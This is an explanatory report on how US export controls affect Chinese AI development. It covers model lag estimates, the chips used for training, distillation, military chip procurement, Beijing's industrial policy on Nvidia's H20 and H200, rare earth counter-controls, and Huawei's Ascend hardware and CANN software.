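| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, when its weights came out in July 2026 | 95 days |
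| thezvi | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Three months probably understates the overall lag. Kimi K3 did best on tasks such as designing web pages, where it beat the leading American models in one public ranking. It did much worse in hacking tests by the British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The public comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. A lag of four to eight months for Chinese AI as a whole fits the evidence better, though the best model is closer on some tasks.

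It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute put the lag at four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

The lead also changes with each release. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of every American model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). That change may partly reflect different tests rather than better American models, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests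 in this index from time to time.

### Which chips trained the leading Chinese models

Most leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek used H800s for the models that made it famous in early 2025. Two months after the release of DeepSeek V4, Bresnick wrote that the company was training its models on US hardware. He also reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training theirs on advanced American chips in other countries.

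The evidence on Kimi K3 is more contested. In July 2026, a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and copied from American models (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The same question applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of K3 according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

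Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was seeking "additional" access to Blackwell chips soon after K3's release, which suggests that it already had some. Moonshot did not necessarily break US law, because it could have rented the chips abroad.

In at least one exception, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has released a model trained on Chinese chips, according to Bresnick. Chinese chips are also becoming more common in the country's data centres, but Nvidia's still dominate the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore mostly evidence of what Chinese developers can do with American chips.

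### What Chinese developers say about shortages

According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 technical paper on the V3.2 model. Developers have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it makes their results look more impressive and might help persuade Washington to relax the controls. But Moonshot's efforts to rent chips suggest that its shortage is real.

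In July 2026 Moonshot AI was planning Kimi K4, a model it wanted to make much larger than K3. By early November it was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). It also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia but dropped it the week BIS published its remote access rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

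Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November 2026. No one can test that forecast yet. If it is right, Moonshot's lag would vary much more than it does now, because the company might still come within a few months of the leaders when it releases a model but then fall further behind for a year.

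Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. A single foreign data centre can now provide Chinese customers with at most 758 H200s without a licence. With that many chips, Moonshot could repeat the K2.5 training run in about seven months, but training a much larger K4 would take years.

### Why the models are closer than the compute

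If the only way to build a better model were to use more compute, Chinese models would be much further behind. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to McGuire. A developer that follows the same path with less compute would therefore have a lag of:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(4.2)

R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. A fivefold gap gives a lag of 13 months and a twentyfold gap gives 25.

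Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it calls this figure speculative. That is 11 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so the formula gives a lag of 20 months. But K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index (148 to 150).

Better methods account for part of the difference. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer calculations, and a developer that trains its model six months later can use what others have learned. Chinese developers have also worked hard on efficiency because their chips are scarce.

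Chinese developers may also have learned from American models directly. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than working out how to produce such answers independently. The White House official accused Moonshot of doing this for Kimi K3, and thezvi also judged the model "somewhat distilled". The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores would lead one to expect.

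Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader but does little to help it take the lead. It also lets American progress speed up Chinese progress, whatever happens to the supply of chips. The lag can therefore be short even when the follower has far less compute.

A final training run also uses only a small part of a company's computing power. Two thousand H800s running at 40% of their peak speed could have trained Kimi K2.5 in about 85 days, but its developer needs more chips for failed experiments, further training and serving users. A chip shortage may therefore mean fewer experiments, slower service or longer waits between models, none of which would appear in a test score.

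A small American lead in AI models does not prove that the controls failed. Chinese developers trained their best models largely on Nvidia chips that they bought before a control took effect, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers. Their success is good evidence that the controls had large gaps, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if those gaps closed, or how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

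The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Thezvi argues that the months "are denser now" because AI is improving faster. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The controls' longer-term effect may depend on developers' revenue. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to fund further investment. A Chinese company that gives away its weights and has few chips to serve customers will find it harder to earn that revenue.

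### How much of the compute gap the controls caused

American companies would probably have far more compute than Chinese ones even without export controls. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected this to rise to nine times by 2027.

McGuire attributes most of this difference to the controls, because Chinese companies cannot spend money on chips they cannot buy. That must explain part of it, but American companies also have larger cloud businesses and easier access to capital, and several began spending heavily on AI before their Chinese competitors did.

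Without the controls, Chinese buyers might now own Nvidia chips equivalent to roughly 2.1 to 2.6 million H100s. According to McGuire, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Nvidia now accounts for just over 60% of the world's AI compute, or about 10 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that China's share of Nvidia's compute would have matched its earlier share of revenue.

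This is about as much as China is thought to have now from all sources. By this calculation, the controls had only a modest effect on the total compute available to China by the end of 2025, although they made it more expensive and forced developers to use slower chips. The calculation is crude, partly because Nvidia's earlier revenue included chips for video games. Without the controls, Chinese companies would also still have had some Huawei chips, and they might have bought a larger share of Nvidia's output once the AI boom began.

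Smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute, based on Epoch AI's median estimate, so the controls would have had a much larger effect if the United States had enforced them fully.

The controls probably matter more for chips made in 2026 and later. Nvidia held 90% of the market for AI compute in China before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei was therefore far behind before October 2022, though the 2020 rules had already cut off its access to TSMC. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory now limit how quickly Chinese companies can replace Nvidia's supply.

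However, Beijing caused some of the 2026 shortage itself by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200. The United States approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. McGuire had warned that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 could give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, but actual sales were a small fraction of that number.

The controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese AI by months rather than years so far. No one can give a precise figure. Part of the current lag would exist without the controls, but a Chinese developer with unrestricted access to chips might have taken the lead, in which case the controls' effect is larger than the lag. Raschka's comparison begins in May 2024 and CAISI's series on hacking in early 2025, both after the controls began, so neither can show whether the lag changed when they took effect.

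### What the Chinese military could get

The best public evidence on whether the controls kept advanced chips from the Chinese military comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Bresnick works. Its researchers examined thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. Bresnick says they include requests for American-designed chips, some of them export-controlled, for use in military systems.

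The Chinese military wanted AI to identify targets, coordinate drone swarms, combine data from sensors and help officers make decisions. Many of its requests were for small sums and had short deadlines, which suggests that it was trying out many ideas. The documents are strong evidence against the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the Chinese military is not interested in his company's products.

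The requests are weaker evidence on whether the military got the chips, because they show only what buyers wanted. Bresnick found no sign that American companies supplied the chips and thinks that other distributors probably did. If the military keeps asking for controlled chips, it probably expects that someone can deliver them, but the documents do not show how many it received or failed to get.

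The controls are poorly suited to stopping small purchases. Five thousand H100s would be less than 1% of the compute in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, yet they could run many military systems. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits fits on a single H200. Some military uses need even less, and Bresnick notes that object-recognition software often does not require advanced chips.

The military can also use AI that civilian companies have trained. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the procurement documents. A soldier who runs an open-weight DeepSeek model benefits from the Nvidia chips that trained it, even if the military owns none. To prevent this, the United States would have to slow civilian AI development across China, which is much harder than keeping chips away from a list of military buyers.

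Bresnick still supports stricter controls because a shortage of advanced chips could limit how widely China's military uses AI. But he describes them as a way to give the Pentagon more time, and advises American forces to prepare for Chinese surveillance and targeting systems that use AI.

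## How China built a protected market for its own chips

For most of 2026 the Chinese government kept Nvidia's H200 out of the country, although the US government had agreed to the sales and Chinese AI companies were short of chips. Blocking the chip worsened the shortage but left more customers for Chinese chipmakers. American controls had already removed much of the chipmakers' foreign competition, and Chinese subsidies and purchasing rules removed more.

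### Why buyers switch suppliers

Before the controls, Chinese cloud companies had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips because Nvidia's were faster and easier to program. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes an interview in which Jensen Huang put Nvidia's earlier market share at about 95%.

The controls made Nvidia an unreliable supplier. Suppose a company can equip a data centre with Nvidia chips for $200 million or with equally powerful Chinese ones for $220 million. If Nvidia's supply stops halfway through, the company will lose $100 million on idle buildings and rewritten software. The Chinese chips are cheaper on average if the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. Between October 2022 and April 2025, the United States restricted Nvidia's A100, A800, H800 and H20 in turn, so a Chinese buyer could reasonably have put the chance much higher.

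A Chinese company that fears losing access to foreign chips can stockpile them, so fear of a cut-off is not enough to create a domestic chip industry. Each company would also prefer that others buy Huawei's chips first, because early buyers help Huawei find faults and their competitors benefit from the fixes. The government dealt with this by directing demand to Chinese chipmakers.

The extra sales fund the development of better products. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that had lost money for years, made a profit of 1.04 billion yuan (about $145 million) in the first half of 2025, on revenue more than forty times that of a year earlier. Buyers also adapt their software to Chinese chips, which makes the next purchase cheaper.

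Protection has worked this way before. During the Napoleonic Wars, fighting disrupted British trade with some parts of the French Empire more than others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the regions that lost more access to British yarn built more mechanised spinning capacity. However, French spinners could get the new machines, while SMIC cannot get EUV machines.

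### A hypothetical learning curve

Manufacturers usually reduce their costs as they produce more, because they find and fix the causes of defects. If cost falls by 20% each time total output to date doubles, then:

C = C₁ × n^(−0.32)

C₁ is the starting cost, n is the number of times total output has multiplied, and −0.32 is the base-2 logarithm of 0.8.

| Total output, compared with the start | Cost per chip, compared with the start |
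|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% |
| 4 times | 64% |
| 8 times | 51% |
| 12 times | 45% |
| 16 times | 41% |

A company that has made 100,000 chips would have to make 1.2 million in total to cut its cost per chip to 45% of the current level. If it can make 400,000 a year, this takes two years and nine months. If its foundry has only enough machines to make 50,000 a year, it takes 22 years. More subsidies for buyers would not speed this up, because the company already has more orders than it can fill.

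A foundry without EUV also has some costs that experience cannot remove, because it has to expose each wafer more times however skilled its engineers become. If those extra steps made up 30% of the original cost and never got cheaper, a twelvefold increase in output would reduce the total to 61% of the original instead of 45%.

These numbers are invented, but a 20% rate is realistic. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average rate of 20% for memory chips, and found that producers carried over little of what they had learned from one generation of chips to the next. If the same is true of processors, SMIC's long experience at 7 nanometres will help it less at 5 nanometres.

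*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimates smaller learning effects than commonly assumed and finds that much of the learning crosses borders, partly through foundries' work with foreign customers. Chinese foundries have lost many of these contacts since 2020.

### Subsidies and purchasing rules

China's main state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about $95 billion in total. It buys stakes in companies such as SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. Local governments add their own money, and state banks lend at low interest rates. The first round came almost five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, so American controls did not cause the policy, but the largest round came after they began.

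Some of the money produced nothing. HSMC, which planned a chip factory in Wuhan costing about $20 billion, collapsed without making a chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund. Goldberg and colleagues found that China's support for chips was not unusually large for the size of its market.

China has used purchasing rules to give its chipmakers customers, in addition to subsidising production. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the rest case by case. The rule covered a large part of the market, because AI data-centre projects had received more than $100 billion of state money since 2021.

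The Financial Times reported that month that local governments in some provinces were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips needed about 30% to 50% more electricity than the H20 for the same work. A data centre that used 40% more electricity at half the price would pay 30% less for electricity than one doing the same work with H20s at full price.

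Beijing has tried to protect its toolmakers too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking to add capacity had to show that at least half of their new equipment would be Chinese, although officials made exceptions where no Chinese machine was suitable. By August 2026 China had also put Chinese AI chips on an official procurement list of "secure and reliable" products and drafted a $295 billion plan for data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

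Chinese chipmakers are protected from Nvidia but still have to compete with one another. Large internet companies have resisted depending on one Chinese supplier. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) points out that Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing. Several of these companies design their own chips. The research firm TrendForce expected such chips to take 23% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026).

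### The H20 warnings

Beijing was turning away the H20, an Nvidia chip that Chinese companies wanted. According to Brookings, Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024. Two weeks after Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access or control. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

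In August officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. According to the Financial Times, in September the regulator told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering a second chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful model that Nvidia had designed for China.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have made the refusal easier by saying in July that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, but not America's best ones. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting.

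### How Beijing rationed the H200

Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but in May 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the chip had brought in no revenue from China. Beijing relented slightly in July. It told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were considering a total below 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested.

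The approvals allowed companies to use the H200 only to train models and required them to run finished models on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received approval for deliveries in August but had to keep most of the chips that Washington had licensed for them outside mainland China.

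By November, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were $2.4 billion, so that figure cannot include most of the Hong Kong stock. Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales of $107.6 billion that quarter.

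### Why Beijing refused

Brookings compares the refusal with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities kept both out of domestic payments while a Chinese network, UnionPay, improved. Merchants put up with worse service for years. Mastercard got its licence only in 2020 and processed its first domestic payment in 2024.

Industrial policy explains the H200 conditions well. Beijing let companies buy the chip for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved the work of running models for Chinese suppliers. Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training without giving up self-sufficiency. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), which opposes the sales, likewise argues that China was using the purchases to gain time for a fuller move to its own chips. Liu's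 *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reports that in September officials signalled they might also allow a new Nvidia workstation chip, again because companies were short of compute.

Brookings also emphasises Chinese distrust of Washington. After the H20, Chinese officials could expect Washington to cut off the H200 as soon as companies depended on it. That is a good reason not to build an industry around the chip, but a weaker reason to refuse it, because H200s already in Chinese data centres would keep working after a new ban. A buyer that expects a ban should buy as many as possible beforehand. Distrust probably matters most as a motive for building a Chinese supply. Fear of a backdoor fits the evidence less well, because Beijing let its leading developers train models on the chips.

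The refusal could also have been a bargaining tactic. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needed more than it needed Nvidia's chips. By rejecting the H20, Beijing could show that it would not give anything in return for a concession it did not want. But industrial policy fits the events of 2026 better. The US trade representative said that chip controls were not a major topic at the May summit, and Beijing eased its H200 restrictions in July without any known American concession.

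### Who sells AI chips in China

TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates by the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. IDC's total was 2.008 million chips, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). The approximate numbers in the table are this total multiplied by each company's share.

| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
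|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | About 380,000 | 19% |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Shipments of non-GPU chips also overtook those of GPUs for the first time, by 1.016 million to 991,000. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the flexible processors that Nvidia and AMD make, while Huawei's Ascend chips are more specialised for AI. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) notes that Chinese companies dominate the non-GPU group. Chinese companies also make GPUs, so their share of the whole market was larger than the non-GPU share of 51%.

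Other statements about Nvidia's position seem to contradict IDC. Huang said in May 2026 that its share in China was zero, and Brookings repeated this in June. Forecasts for the whole of 2026 fall in between, and estimates for 2025 range from 34% to 55%:

| Source | Period | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in Tom's Hardware | 2025 | Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped | 55% |
| Bernstein, an investment firm | 2025 | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | 40% |
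| TrendForce | 2025 | All foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market | 34% |
| Huang | May 2026 | Nvidia's share, not further defined | 0% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped | 34% |
| Bernstein | Forecast for 2026 | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | 8% |
| TrendForce | Forecast for 2026 | All foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market | 21% |

The estimates for 2025 already differ by 21 percentage points, so much of the disagreement comes from what each firm counts. Huang was probably talking about the advanced chips that Nvidia could officially sell. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, which fits Kress's statement in May that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 there.

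IDC's 678,000 chips must therefore be other products, or have arrived by another route. They could include less powerful chips that need no licence, older stock held by distributors, and smuggled chips. According to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. AdValorem says IDC's count excluded both, but gives no clear evidence. Smuggling alone probably cannot explain the number, because IDC counted more chips in six months than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025, which was equivalent to 660,000 H100s.

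Counting chips is also a poor measure of compute. If every Huawei chip in IDC's count were an Ascend 910C, Huawei's total would be about 6.9 billion TPP. Nvidia's would be 1.6 billion if all its chips were H20s and 10.7 billion if they were all H200s. Without the product list, nobody can tell which company supplied more compute. All of the shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and Nvidia chips already installed in China.

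"Zero" therefore fairly describes Nvidia's official sales of advanced chips in early 2026, but not the market as a whole. Even official sales were no longer zero once Nvidia began delivering H200s. Brookings' broader point that Nvidia will not regain its old position does not depend on the figure.

The protected market has grown less than Huawei's share suggests. Chinese buyers received about 4 million AI chips in 2025 and about 2 million in the first half of 2026, which is about the same rate. If the two counts are comparable, Chinese chipmakers replaced the missing Nvidia chips but added little to the total supply.

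### What happens when American suppliers leave

Economists have used data on thousands of companies to study the break-up of supply chains. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Fed paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), uses records of which American companies supplied which Chinese ones. It compares suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with suppliers whose customers did not.

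The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. They may have feared that these customers would be restricted next, or found that checking each one cost too much. The controls therefore gave Chinese suppliers potential customers beyond the companies on the Entity List.

American suppliers did not make up for the lost business elsewhere. The study found no sign that they formed more relationships with customers in the United States or friendly countries. Their share prices fell about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value, and they later had lower profits and fewer employees. This is one reason American chip companies argue that controls reduce the money they have for research.

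The study is more informative about the American side of the break than the Chinese side. A customer that loses an American supplier may not switch to a Chinese one, since it can buy from Japan or Europe, or do without. Product teardowns give more direct evidence of substitution. Nikkei and the Tokyo firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions found that Chinese parts made up 47% of the value of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, 18 percentage points more than in a Huawei phone from 2020.

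Substitution can also make companies less efficient. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. In fields with more separation, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and market values. Patents are an imperfect measure, because Chinese governments have long paid companies to file them. Still, the result is consistent with a policy under which companies do more of their own research but use worse or more expensive inputs.

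### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has responded to the controls with its own. In July 2023 it announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. Gallium is used in radar and phone amplifiers, and germanium in optical fibre and night-vision equipment. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium, mostly as a by-product of refining aluminium. Other countries could produce it, but had stopped because Chinese gallium was cheap.

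On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Like the American controls, this ban was partly evaded. Reuters found that US imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply in the following months, although Thailand has only one antimony smelter and Mexico mines very little antimony.

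Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage. These metals are used in the strong magnets inside car motors, drones and missiles, and China makes about 90% of such magnets. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began to require licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago factory for a week.

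Washington responded by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July after Beijing agreed to approve more rare earth exports. Lutnick said the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 again was part of the same deal, although officials had cited national security when they restricted the chip.

On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its controls to companies half-owned by listed firms, China announced its own version of the American rules on foreign-made goods. A product made anywhere could need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The general American threshold for China is 25%. Chinese officials would also review case by case any exports of rare earths for making 14-nanometre or more advanced chips. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules, and later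 the gallium ban, while the United States suspended its half-ownership rule. China's April licensing requirements for rare earths stayed in force.

In 2022 China responded to the chip controls with little more than a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Three years later it got a new US rule suspended within six weeks. This leverage has limits, since BIS still published its remote access rule in November 2026, during the truce.

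Mineral controls can also create competitors for the country that imposes them. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that after China restricted rare earth exports around 2010, industries outside China that depended heavily on rare earths innovated more and increased their exports. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee lets MP Materials invest without fear that cheap Chinese supplies will return, much as Huawei can invest while Beijing keeps most of Nvidia's chips out.

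## Where hardware, software and models have separated, and where they have not

Chinese AI developers now do much of their work on different chips from those American developers use, and those chips need different low-level software. Above that level, developers in both countries still share most of their programming tools, research methods and open-weight models. A Chinese company can therefore move a finished model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's much more easily than it can train a new one on Huawei's.

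### Many weak chips or a few strong ones

Huawei's Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit precision. Huawei compensates by linking many more chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack.

Developers spread a large model over many chips, which must exchange results for every token. In Nvidia's rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others but only 100 to chips in another rack, according to Epoch AI, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack. A chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix sends only 400 gigabytes a second, but it can reach all 383 others at that speed. Zuo, Lin and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) that data moves less than 3% slower between servers than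 within one.

The table compares these systems with the Atlas 950, which Huawei began selling in 2026. Link speeds are for one direction, so they are half the figures Nvidia usually quotes.

| | Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (quadrillion operations a second) | About 340 | About 580 | About 940 |
| Link speed per chip (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 840 |
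| Power (kilowatts) | About 140 | About 560 | About 1,600 |

The CloudMatrix power figure is an estimate by SemiAnalysis. The table's figure for the Atlas 950 is 16 times the roughly 100 kilowatts that Huawei lists for a cabinet of 64 chips. This excludes the cabinets that hold only networking equipment.

Per kilowatt, Nvidia's rack has more than twice the peak speed of CloudMatrix and about four times that of the Atlas 950. This matters less in China than it would in the United States, because China generates more than twice as much electricity, according to Brookings, and some local governments subsidise it for data centres with Chinese chips. The shortage of chips is a bigger problem. Linking chips makes them more useful for large models, but Huawei still has to get each one from a foundry. It had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei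 unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), and at full size those would contain at least 384,000 chips.

The Atlas 950 is also smaller than Huawei first promised. In September 2025 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, announced a system of 8,192 chips, each with 144 gigabytes of memory. He claimed it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's next system and 6.7 times the computing power (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The version Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Zhang, Li and Zheng (2026) in *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, and the product specification lists 96 gigabytes of memory per chip.

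According to Epoch AI, Huawei also cannot give every chip in an 8,192-chip system full-speed access to all the others. It would connect 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system. Data going to a distant group would pass through shared links, where it might have to wait. Software can reduce these delays by placing the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips.

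Xu told Yicai Global that only linked systems could overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking (*Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, 2026). Huawei began work on its linking technology in 2019, the year the United States put it on the Entity List. The controls probably made this approach more urgent, but American companies use it too. Google links up to 9,216 of its own AI chips in one system, and Nvidia plans a system of 576 chips for 2028.

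### What CUDA and CANN do

Most AI developers in both countries write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Facebook. A PyTorch program might multiply two tables of numbers without specifying how a particular chip should do it. Those instructions are in a kernel, a small program written for the chip. CUDA gives developers a language for writing kernels, a compiler and large libraries of ready-made kernels. CANN has counterparts to most of CUDA's components.

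| Task | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Ready-made kernels | cuDNN and other libraries | CANN operator library |
| Exchanging data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Connecting to PyTorch | Built into PyTorch | An add-on, torch_npu |
| Serving a model to many users | vLLM | vLLM-Ascend |

The add-on matches each PyTorch operation to a CANN kernel, so a developer whose program uses only common operations may have to change little more than the name of the device. Zuo and colleagues call the process "almost friction-free", which is Huawei's view of its own product. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, is less favourable. It describes vLLM-Ascend as a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original, changes quickly and has only some of the features available on Nvidia's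 chips.

Porting is hardest when a developer has written its own kernels for speed, as leading AI companies do. On an Nvidia chip, a programmer typically specifies what one thread does to one piece of data, and the hardware runs thousands of threads at once. An Ascend core has separate units for matrices and for vectors (lists of numbers). According to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend, the vector unit works from a local buffer of about 192 kilobytes.

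That buffer holds 98,304 16-bit numbers. When a program adds two lists of a million numbers each, the buffer must hold both inputs and the result, so the chip can handle at most 32,768 pairs at a time. The programmer has to divide each list into at least 31 pieces and arrange for each piece to arrive when the unit is ready for it. A kernel tuned for Nvidia's threads is of little use for this.

Huawei's newer chips differ less from Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 adds support for Nvidia's style of programming with threads and can fetch data in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512, which suits scattered data better. Xu also promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, which would let outside programmers find and fix faults.

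Portable compilers reduce the work further. In TileLang, for example, a programmer describes a calculation as operations on blocks of data, and a compiler turns this into code for different chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that DeepSeek included TileLang kernels with its V3.2 model. The compiler still needs good support for each chip, and programmers may have to tune the most important kernels by hand.

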